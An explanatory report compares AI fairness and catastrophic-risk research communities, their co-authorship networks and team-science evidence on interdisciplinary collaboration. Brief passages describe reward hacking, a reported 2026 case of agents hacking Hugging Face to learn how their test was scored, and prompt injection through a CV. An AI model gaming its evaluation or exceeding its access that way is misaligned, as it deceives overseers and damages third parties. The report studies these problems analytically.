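# Can fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers work together on shared AI problems? What team-science research shows

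## Who are the two communities, and which technical problems do they share?

Two research communities study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems go wrong. Fairness research deals with discrimination, accountability and the harm that AI systems do to people now; many sources call the wider community "AI ethics". Catastrophic-risk research, usually called "AI safety", aims to prevent AI from causing very large harm, including the loss of human control over it. The two communities have separate histories, meeting places and funders, but they share some technical problems, above all how to decide what to reward a system for in training and how to test what it does afterwards.

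### Two histories

Fairness research has the older history. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to the period after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and government programmes, when researchers began to ask whether standardised tests and hiring procedures treated groups unequally. Between 1966 and 1976 they wrote formal definitions of fairness between groups and found that some of them contradict one another. For example, a test can predict job performance equally well in two groups and still reject a larger share of the capable candidates in one of them. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), this first wave of research ended with no agreed way to tell whether a test is fair, and machine-learning researchers have faced the same difficulties since 2011.

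Those later researchers first gathered at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency within a large machine-learning conference. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes the group's move from there to its own conference, now called FAccT. Public incidents drove the growth, and Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, list cases from 2016 to 2018 in recruiting, criminal sentencing, voter profiling and facial recognition. At the first FAccT, in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, which showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and worst on darker-skinned women.

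Catastrophic-risk research grew out of a philosophical worry that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this argument to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct effort where it does the most good, took up the cause early and still influences the field heavily. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark event, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community on forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks and a shared jargon, and saw a risk that everyone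 would come to think alike. In 2024, the critics Gebru and Émile Torres tied the field's intellectual roots to the eugenics tradition, a charge that *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats.

The philosophy became an engineering agenda in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and held that researchers could study these without invoking superintelligence. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, and they sorted its possible accidents into five problems:

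- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to its goal.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The designers know what they want but cannot afford to check it often, so they train on cheaper signals such as visible dirt.
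- **Safe exploration.** While trying out mopping strategies, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that worked in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues describe one source of reward hacking as Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. For example, more cleaning uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The same paper includes fairness in a short list of neighbouring topics and cites work on discrimination in hiring by algorithm. The field has since widened, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points to a 2022 survey that counted monitoring and systemic effects as part of safety.

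### Where they publish and who pays

Fairness researchers have two main conferences, FAccT and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), which both began in 2018. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 papers from the two. They found no peer-reviewed conference for catastrophic-risk research, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. They note that the newest work in this field often appears as preprints or on blogs such as LessWrong. Both groups also publish at general machine-learning conferences, and both attend the annual conference of a newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

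The two communities' funding differs in kind as well as amount. Catastrophic-risk research relies on a few large philanthropic funders. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also lists the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK government's AI Security Institute as funders. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) adds the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies, and suspects that much of this wealth would shrink if AI companies lost their value.

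Fairness research gets its funding from a wider range of universities, public research councils, foundations and companies, so the total is hard to estimate. Tollon and Vallor mention a six-year, £15.9 million British programme and a five-year, $7.5 million gift from Facebook to an ethics institute in Munich. They also report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter have disbanded responsible-AI teams since the race to sell generative AI began. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative (Omidyar Network, 2025). It covers areas from the arts to labour and democracy, so only part of the money can go to fairness research.

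### What each counts as a failure

Catastrophic-risk researchers tend to diagnose a failure as a badly specified objective, which led the system to pursue something its designers did not intend. In Roytburg and Miller's account, fairness researchers look instead at the institutions around the system, whose past inequalities the system encodes and applies at scale. On that view, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still fail. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), members of the fairness community had by 2021 become more willing to discuss cases where they would prefer no technical system at all, such as facial recognition for the police.

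Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed by the risks each one covers. The fairness papers were most often about bias in automated decisions, and the catastrophic-risk papers were most often about misspecified systems. Fairness researchers wrote almost all the papers about people who cannot contest an automated decision and about algorithms that manage workers. Catastrophic-risk researchers wrote almost all the papers about colluding agents and about malicious outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal. Both groups wrote about unreliable benchmarks and unsuitable metrics.

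The cleaning robot was fictional, but in 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a real multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving mentions the hack in describing the researchers it funds. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test they were taking.

The labels "ethics" and "safety" are rough. The 2012 conference that Tollon and Vallor call the first on the ethics of AI was about artificial general intelligence and whether superintelligent machines would stay predictable, which most people would now call safety topics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers across the whole area for *Studying People to Study AI*. They dropped the two labels and asked people to choose between technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work. Roytburg and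 Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers and put 51% of those with two or more papers in a "mixed" category. That count is generous, because one keyword from the other side's list is enough to make an author mixed. Co-authorship between the two sides remains rare, and there is open hostility, including the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Still, many researchers would have trouble saying which community they belong to.

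### How people's judgements train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but does not make it follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Developers then work on alignment, the technical task of making a system pursue what they or its users intend. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in outline goes like this:

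1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. They adjust it until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher scores.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

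A standard formula connects scores to choices in the second step. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point gap gives 73% and a two-point gap gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had already proposed something close to this, which was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions where nobody has time to judge. Developers today also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as tests on computer code, and use other models as judges. Whatever the source of the score, somebody has to decide what earns it and turn that decision into data or code, which is called reward specification. Bo and colleagues observe that in training from human feedback,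 the person serves as a training signal and is not the subject of the research.

### How researchers test the result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare many models on equal terms. An audit checks one or a few systems against a stated standard, and the auditors often come from outside the company that built the system. *Gender Shades* was an audit whose standard was equal accuracy across skin types and sexes. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke behaviour that the developer wants to rule out. Red-teaming can find failures in cases that a benchmark's designers didn't think to include, but it doesn't measure how common those failures are.

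All of these depend on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Bo and colleagues interviewed technical researchers who complained about this themselves, including one who criticized colleagues' "obsession with a single metric".

### A hiring assistant

Suppose an employer wants a language model to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. Recruiters compare pairs of draft recommendations, and the employer fits a reward model to their choices and uses it to train the language model. Suppose also that some able applicants have career gaps, and that for these applicants recruiters prefer "reject" to "interview" 60% of the time.

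By the formula above, the reward model will score "reject" about 0.4 points higher. Before training, the assistant writes each draft half the time. Training multiplies the probability of each draft by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting, and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 1, the assistant ends up rejecting 60% of these applicants, as the recruiters did. With β at 0.1, a much looser penalty, it rejects 98%, far more than the recruiters did.

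A catastrophic-risk researcher will recognise Goodhart's law here. The score was a reasonable guide to the recruiters' opinions until training pushed hard on it, and this researcher will worry about what else scores well, perhaps a confident tone regardless of the facts. A fairness researcher will want to know who has career gaps (people who raised children or fell ill, among others), which recruiters did the rating, and why applicants had no say in what counts as a good candidate. For that researcher, 60% was already too high. Both are asking whether the score captures what it should, and for whom.

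Testing raises the same question. Suppose the employer builds a benchmark from the recruiters' own past choices. On applicants with a gap, an assistant that rejects everyone agrees with the recruiters 60% of the time, while one that rejects a random 60% agrees only 52% of the time. The harsher assistant scores higher because the benchmark measures agreement with recruiters, not applicants' ability. An audit using pairs of applications that differ only in the gap would expose the problem quickly. A red team would test for other problems, such as whether an applicant can hide an instruction to the assistant in a CV.

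### Kinds of joint research

The fairness researcher and the catastrophic-risk researcher could study this assistant together in several ways. *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), from the US National Academies, uses "cross-disciplinary" for any collaboration between disciplines towards a shared objective. In multidisciplinary work, each discipline contributes separately, as when one researcher writes a report's chapter on bias and the other writes its chapter on reward hacking. Interdisciplinary work blends concepts from both disciplines, as in a single test of whether harder training against the score widens the gap between groups of applicants. Transdisciplinary work advances and integrates the theories and methods themselves, which here might mean a new account of what a reward model should represent when the people it affects disagree. The National Academies warn that funders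 and researchers often use these terms interchangeably.

They differ mostly in integration, which means combining team members' distinct expertise and work into one result rather than working side by side. Colleen Cuddy, who studies research teams at Stanford, distinguishes four types. In social integration, people come to accept one another as a group, though they may still produce separate work. In cognitive integration, they share crucial information and know which colleague has which expertise. Knowledge integration merges two unrelated bodies of knowledge into one, and conceptual integration reaches a new interpretation by working out how concepts relate.

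The National Academies define team science as interdependent research by two or more people. The science of team science is the empirical study of how such teams form, work and succeed or fail. Psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and scholars of organisations and communication contribute to this field.

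## How far apart are they, measured by papers and co-authors?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart fairness and catastrophic-risk research are by counting who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh by comparing what the papers are about. Researchers tend to write with others in their own field, though probably less than the headline figure suggests, and the two literatures cover several of the same technical problems.

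### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The pair drew up 114 keywords for safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 for ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial on 225 papers, keywords alone wrongly accepted 41% of the papers that were not safety research and 56% of those that were not ethics research. So they had a language model read the title and abstract of each matching paper and discard those whose main topic was neither. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

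A paper's label depends on which list its keywords came from. Of the papers, 44.6% were purely safety, 45.9% purely ethics and 9.5% mixed. Authors were labelled the same way, using the combined keywords from all their papers.

The 9.5% depends heavily on the two keyword lists. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "hate speech", "copyright" and "meaningful human control". A paper on explaining loan decisions to customers could therefore count as safety research, and one on keeping humans in control of weapons could count as ethics. A paper that matches only one keyword can't count as mixed, whatever it contains. Other people would divide the two fields differently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They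 argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk, but anyone who accepted it would have to count most of the ethics papers as safety research.

For the main analysis, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had co-written a paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors in the same category. The share was 73.5% among links involving a safety author and 68.2% among links involving an ethics author.

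### What the 83.1% counts

The overall figure is higher than both groups' own figures because each link between the groups counts once in the overall figure but counts against both groups separately. In every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the groups. So 83 of the 100 links stay within a group, compared with 47 of the 64 that involve a safety author and 36 of the 53 that involve an ethics author.

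These sums add up only if every author is assigned to one side, but 51% of the authors in this network are mixed. Someone who has written only safety papers also cannot share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because the shared paper would count towards both their labels. Every crossing link must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, and they do not explain how they did this. They describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which cannot be right when half the network is mixed.

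If authors had chosen partners without regard to category, about 51% of links would have stayed within one, far below the observed 83%. Part of this gap comes from the method, because an author's label is based on the same papers that create the links. In a simple example, every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the majority label. Two people who share one of these papers will then have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers either side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, but this can't correct for the problem because it also removes the connection between labels and papers. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors by the papers they didn't write together. Some separation would very likely remain, but nobody has yet shown how much.

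Roytburg and Miller also built a network that linked papers sharing an author. Overall, 71.2% of links stayed within a category, but only 46.5% of links from safety papers did. More than half of the links from safety papers therefore led to ethics papers, which is far from the "deeply insular" structure the abstract describes. They attribute the difference to a small number of authors who write in both fields.

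### Paths between the groups

Another way to measure distance is to count steps through the network. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. The table gives the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
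| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise the five-step result, where only 16.9% of cross-group pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. But pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often (15.0%), so the ethics side is itself loosely connected. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

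The 21.5% is also hard to explain. Once the labels are shuffled, a cross-group pair is just a random pair, so the figure should be close to the average for all pairs. The three figures in the table would average 21.5% only if safety authors outnumbered ethics authors by about five to one. Among authors with a pure label, the ratio is about five to four, which would give a chance figure of 18.6% and shrink the shortfall from nearly five points to less than two. Perhaps the shuffle included mixed authors as a third group, and these are better connected than the rest.

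The study's other main claim is that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figures are still 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics. As in many research networks, a few prolific people connect the rest.

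When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero, and they took this as a sign of extreme fragility. But the share also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network. One per cent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so the test had probably removed the people whose share it was meant to measure. The share of links within a category rose from 83.1% to 89.7% when they removed 200 authors, which is better evidence of dependence on a few people.

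The abstract also mistakenly attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to "just 5% of papers". The matching figure in the results, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of *authors*. Roytburg and Miller left the mistake in the version they published in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), although they dropped the abstract's sentence about removing a few authors or papers.

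Even if all its figures are correct, the study has two limitations. It leaves out preprints and blogs, where much catastrophic-risk research appears. It also compares the real network only with randomised ones, and any two specialities would look separate next to those. Finding out whether this divide is unusual would require the same analysis of another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

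### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the subject matter of the 3,550 papers they had collected, separately from co-authorship. They listed 60 kinds of risk for fairness research and 56 for catastrophic-risk research, and made a list of remedies for each field. One of them then labelled every paper twice, first using its own field's list and then using both lists combined, with up to three categories each time. They counted a paper as an overlap if it received a category from the other field's list. They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually from different angles.

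| Shared risk | Angle in fairness research | Angle in catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | People get no explanation of a decision, or one they cannot act on | Developers cannot understand, monitor or control what happens inside a model |
| Misspecified systems | Communication between people and systems breaks down, and new biases appear in use | Developers specify the wrong requirements because they don't understand the system |
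| Unreliable benchmarks and results | Tests miss unequal outcomes | Tests miss weak performance, misuse or dangerous capabilities |
| Weak governance | Nobody is liable or accountable | Nobody ensures that systems are robust and reliable |
| Undisclosed training data | Data may be unlawful, abusive or someone else's property | Data affects what a model can do and what it memorises |
| Changed conditions after training | A system that was fair stops being fair | A system that worked stops working |
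| Malicious use | People give systems unethical commands and, in newer work, get round their safeguards | People get round safeguards or poison the training data |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh single out learning human values and preferences as perhaps the most striking overlap among the remedies. Fairness researchers have worked on drawing out the values of many different people and encoding them in systems, while catastrophic-risk researchers have worked on inferring values from what people do and training with human feedback. Both fields also work on preventing misuse, the mathematics of how AI systems behave, how people and AI systems interact, and explaining a model's outputs.

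Each field also has methods the other hardly uses. Catastrophic-risk researchers almost never involve affected people in designing a system, and they rarely study fairness for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Fairness researchers rarely trace the circuits inside a neural network that produce a behaviour, and they do not monitor a model's written reasoning for problems. Fairness researchers also pay much more attention to working conditions and the environment than catastrophic-risk researchers do, while only catastrophic-risk researchers try to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives.

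These comparisons rest on one person's reading of titles and abstracts, and a second reader might well have labelled many papers differently. Some of the categories are also unclear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning (making a model forget particular data) both as a method found only in catastrophic-risk research and as one the two fields share.

How they gathered the papers matters more. The fairness set contains every paper from two conferences, while the catastrophic-risk set comes from many laboratories and individuals and includes preprints. The fairness set therefore misses fairness papers from general machine-learning conferences, and some of the differences between the sets may come from comparing conferences with laboratories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and would probably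 show the most overlap.

For a later revision, they used a language model to score the full text of all but 19 papers, rather than just the abstracts. Each paper got one score from 1 to 4 for how seriously it engages with the other field and another for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The model classified 75% of the fairness papers and 60% of the catastrophic-risk papers as never referring to the other field. It gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both scales, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class these as disengaged, one of their four ways of dealing with the divide.

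The exact percentages are uncertain. When the two researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, the general picture would be wrong only if the model had made a great many mistakes.

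### What researchers say about themselves

Counting papers doesn't explain why people choose their collaborators. For catastrophic-risk research, the fullest explanation is in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues. It describes the field as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

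Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By the time the student looks for a co-author, the community has already supplied the reading list and much of the career plan. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the fairness community in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh know of no equivalent study of it, so it would be unwise to assume that fairness researchers find their colleagues in the same way.

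The survey by Bo and colleagues covers both communities but sorts people by type of work, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one type. The technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines significantly less often than the sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Respondents also rated four scenarios, and the disciplines hardly differed in how severe they thought these were. On average, respondents put both biased decisions and human extinction in the high-risk half.

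Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers, some of whom blamed the separation on practical obstacles. One had trouble finding experts in human-centred AI to work with. A doctoral student wanted to do sociotechnical research but had an adviser who cared about benchmarks, so the student planned to slip it into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Interviewees had mixed views of IASEAI, which exists partly to bring the communities together. One thought it still leaned towards the safety side because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found the attempts at bridging superficial.

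However, most of the respondents came through IASEAI's conference, and people who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are probably more open to the other side than those who don't. So the real divide may well be wider than it appears from these answers.

Two broader surveys help less because neither compares fairness researchers with catastrophic-risk researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts and finds that those least familiar with safety ideas worry least about catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts on AI risk chose their three greatest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 22.1% chose disinformation.

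### Separate teams, shared subjects

Two fields can be socially separate and still study overlapping subjects, because social ties and subject matter are different measurements. In the hiring assistant example, a fairness researcher might present a paper at FAccT on how recruiters' ratings penalise career gaps, while a safety laboratory posts a preprint on reward models that exaggerate their raters' preferences. Both papers are about learning from human judgements, and a reader could put their abstracts in the same category. They might still share no authors and not cite each other. In a single set of papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared categories in the abstracts but few references to the other field in the full texts.

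Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. The interviews give this some support, but researchers in the same category can have quite different questions. Among those studying changed conditions after training, for example, one may ask whether a lending model stays fair when the applicants change, and another whether a robot can still do its tasks in a new building. They might use some of the same statistics and still have little reason to write a paper together.

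The few papers that combine the fields suggest where joint work comes easily. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's full-text analysis, 59 papers scored high on both scales. Of these, 18 deal with moral reasoning, about three times the rate among the disengaged papers, and 15 deal with reward models, about two and a half times the rate. They typically apply a safety method, such as reward modelling, to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 deals with making systems robust against attacks and unfamiliar inputs, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

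## What does team science show about crossing disciplines, and how strong is the evidence?

Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers rarely write papers together, so the nearest evidence on how a joint team would perform comes from the limited research on other scientific teams. The National Academies reviewed this research in 2025 and concluded that the science of team science "is not yet well developed". Much of the advice comes from organisational psychology and other work on teams in general, and scientific teams may differ from other teams in important ways.

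The same institution had faced this problem in the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), which relied mainly on studies of military, business and health-care teams, on the grounds that these share many of the difficulties of scientific teams. A company's project team, for example, also has to combine expertise from several departments. By 2025 the evidence had not improved much, and the National Academies still called most of the support for recommended practices anecdotal or correlational.

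Scientific teams are hard to study. A researcher who wants to observe one needs all its members to take part, preferably for years, but scientists are busy, belong to several teams at once and sometimes distrust surveys and interviews. Research on scientific teams is also rarely funded, according to the National Academies, although funders pay for the teams themselves and for research on teams in companies and the armed forces.

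Evidence on how to start a collaboration is especially thin. *Promoting Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration* (2023), a systematic review, scanned 3,140 items published since 2000 and found only 14 empirical studies of ways to bring researchers from different disciplines together. Seven analysed an actual intervention, such as a university grant scheme, a workshop or a website, and all seven reported more collaboration afterwards. But one of the seven compared co-authorship before and after a grant scheme without examining whether the scheme had caused the change, and four others interviewed between 9 and 15 people each.

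### Seven features that make science teams hard to run

The National Research Council named seven features that create difficulties for a scientific team:

1. High diversity of membership. People from different disciplines, institutions or countries may use different technical language and want different things from the work.
2. Deep knowledge integration. The project has to merge what its members know, and some of them may fear losing their identity as specialists.
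3. Large size. Each additional person needs information from the others, and some may leave the work to their colleagues.
4. Goal misalignment with other teams. A large project often contains several teams with aims of their own. Poor alignment between teams was one reason why, by 2012, the James Webb Space Telescope was expected to cost nine times as much as planned.
5. Permeable boundaries. People join and leave, and sometimes non-scientists join. At a research centre in Mexico, scientists bred maize and wheat that many farmers did not want, until they brought farmers into the project.
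6. Geographic dispersion. Members have fewer shared working hours and fewer chances to talk informally.
7. High task interdependence. One person's work depends on what another person does.

The committee chose these features partly from research and partly from its own judgement, so the list does not rank them or give the size of their effects. It also advised against adding people or disciplines that a problem does not need.

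Even a small joint project on the hiring assistant would probably have at least four of the seven. Its members would come from different fields and probably different cities, they would have to agree on what a good recommendation is, and nobody could train the reward model until they had agreed on what recruiters should rate. This is an inference, as is every other application of team science to fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers here, because none of the studies in this section looked at a team with members from both groups.

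### Disciplines and universities

Crossing disciplines often means crossing institutions as well, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes trouble. Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University tried to separate them by studying projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (2003) describes 62 projects from a programme that ran in 1998 and 1999. The final version of the study followed in 2005, and its abstract appears in *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from the US National Evolutionary Synthesis Center (NESCent).

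Projects whose lead investigators came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as other projects, but those with lead investigators from more universities reported fewer and were significantly less well coordinated. Meeting in person helped slightly.

A larger study, Cummings and Kiesler's (2007) *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, covered 491 projects and again found that projects with more universities had fewer outcomes, which included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Two kinds of coordination, dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators, predicted success particularly well, but projects with more universities did less coordinating.

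Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis to measure how much of the link between the number of universities and outcomes remained once they accounted for coordination. They concluded that insufficient coordination explained the penalty. If that is right, a team spread over several universities can avoid much of the penalty by coordinating more, although this takes time. But the analysis can't establish whether coordination led to better outcomes or followed from them. Investigators on a project that is going well may find it easier to keep meeting and sharing results.

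Investigators also reported the outcomes of their own projects. They know things that publication counts miss, such as whether a student learned a new method or whether the software works, but they also have reasons to describe a funded project favorably. If everyone exaggerated equally, projects could still be compared. But someone who enjoyed a collaboration may remember both the coordination and the results as better than they were, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are. Self-reports are also weak evidence of whether other scientists found the results correct or useful.

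The finding that more disciplines did no harm is also uncertain, because a modest harm could easily have gone unnoticed among only 62 projects. The National Research Council describes a later study by Cummings and colleagues of more than 549 information-technology research groups, which measured productivity five to nine years on. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less in groups that spanned more disciplines or more institutions. Counting disciplines also doesn't show whether anyone combined them, since a computer scientist and a lawyer can share a grant, write separate papers and still report good outcomes.

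In their third study, from 2008, Cummings and Kiesler looked at 3,911 pairs of collaborators. According to the abstract on NESCent's list, earlier experience with a collaborator partly lowered the barriers of distance and discipline. Pairs who had already done a project together also had stronger working ties. Some of this may be selection, since people who could not work together the first time rarely apply for a second grant. A funder who wants experienced pairs still has to pay for some first projects, including those that end the partnership.

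### Fewer papers, more citations

Interdisciplinary work can also be judged from publication records, not only from self-reports. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko analysed about 32,000 articles by almost 900 scientists at US research centres in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), a draft of a paper published in 2017. They scored each article's interdisciplinarity from 0 to 1 based on the fields of the works it cited, giving more weight to fields that are far apart. For example, an article that cites chemical engineering and anthropology scores higher than one that cites chemical engineering and civil engineering.

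An increase of 0.1 in a scientist's average interdisciplinarity score went with 7.7% fewer papers over a career and 6.9% more citations. The drop in papers could be because slower writers prefer interdisciplinary topics. But when Leahey and her colleagues compared each scientist with themselves in different periods, they found that people published less when their work was more interdisciplinary. Citations were also less predictable, with more hits and more flops. Among scientists who had written both kinds of paper, the standard deviation of citations, a measure of spread, averaged 30.4 for their more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the rest.

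The penalty appeared only among scientists who combined distant fields within a single paper. When the researchers counted the fields each scientist cited, ignoring how distant the fields were, those who cited more fields published more papers. Scientists who wrote separate papers in different disciplines also published more. A researcher who writes one paper on discrimination in hiring and another on reward hacking would therefore not be expected to publish less, while one who studies both in the same experiment might. Academic employers who count papers thus give researchers a reason to work side by side rather than integrate their work.

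*Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017), a summary for a wider audience, attributes the productivity penalty mainly to the extra time it takes to plan, coordinate and do the research, and treats peer review as a smaller obstacle. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. More interdisciplinary articles did not spend longer under review, but that comparison covered 711 articles from only two journals, all of them accepted. On coordination, Leahey and colleagues had survey answers about 68 recent papers. Respondents reported less clear and more difficult communication on the more interdisciplinary papers, but neither difference was statistically significant.

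In the same draft, repeated work with the same collaborators reduced the penalty, which fits what Cummings and Kiesler found in their pairs. Scientists in fields where interdisciplinary work is already common also faced almost no penalty, perhaps because they had better training for it or more sympathetic reviewers.

It is less clear whether such projects have more trouble getting funding. In three of the 14 studies in *Promoting Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration*, researchers said they do, though 40% of respondents in one of the three did not agree. Almost everyone who applies for grants finds it hard, so opinions like these can't replace a comparison of actual grant applications.

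### Ten years of tobacco research

Leahey and her colleagues measured papers, which can be interdisciplinary even with a single author. Hall, Stokols and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Value of Team Science*, compared ways of funding research. They followed six US centres for research on tobacco use from 1999 to 2009. The National Cancer Institute had required these centres to develop concepts and methods that went beyond any one discipline, and the centres ran 39 main projects in total. The researchers compared them with 21 ordinary tobacco research grants that lasted ten years and 39 others that matched the centres' projects in length and timing.

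The centres started slowly but later published more than either group of grants, so an evaluation after two years would have underrated them. In the second year they published six papers, while the ten-year grants produced 28. By the fifth year the centres had published 161 papers in total, compared with 128 for the ten-year grants. After ten years the totals were 579 for the centres, 359 for the ten-year grants and 251 for the matched grants. All three groups published in about equally prominent journals.

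These totals favour the centres because the 579 papers include work from pilot studies and shared services such as statistics, for which each centre received additional money. When Hall and colleagues compared only the centres' main projects with individual grants, the projects averaged 1.66 papers a year, against 1.70 for the ten-year grants and 1.01 for the matched grants. At that rate, the main projects would account for roughly 370 of the 579 papers. The other 200 or so came from pilots, shared services and work between centres, and the study does not show whether spending the same money on ordinary grants would have produced more papers.

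The centres did have fewer projects that produced no papers, one of 39 compared with ten of the 39 matched grants. One very productive scientist accounted for much of the ten-year grants' average, which would have been 1.09 papers a year without that person's two grants. Hall and colleagues suggest that regular meetings, reviews and site visits kept the centres' projects progressing. If so, some of the benefit came from supervision, which a funder could also provide to a single-discipline team.

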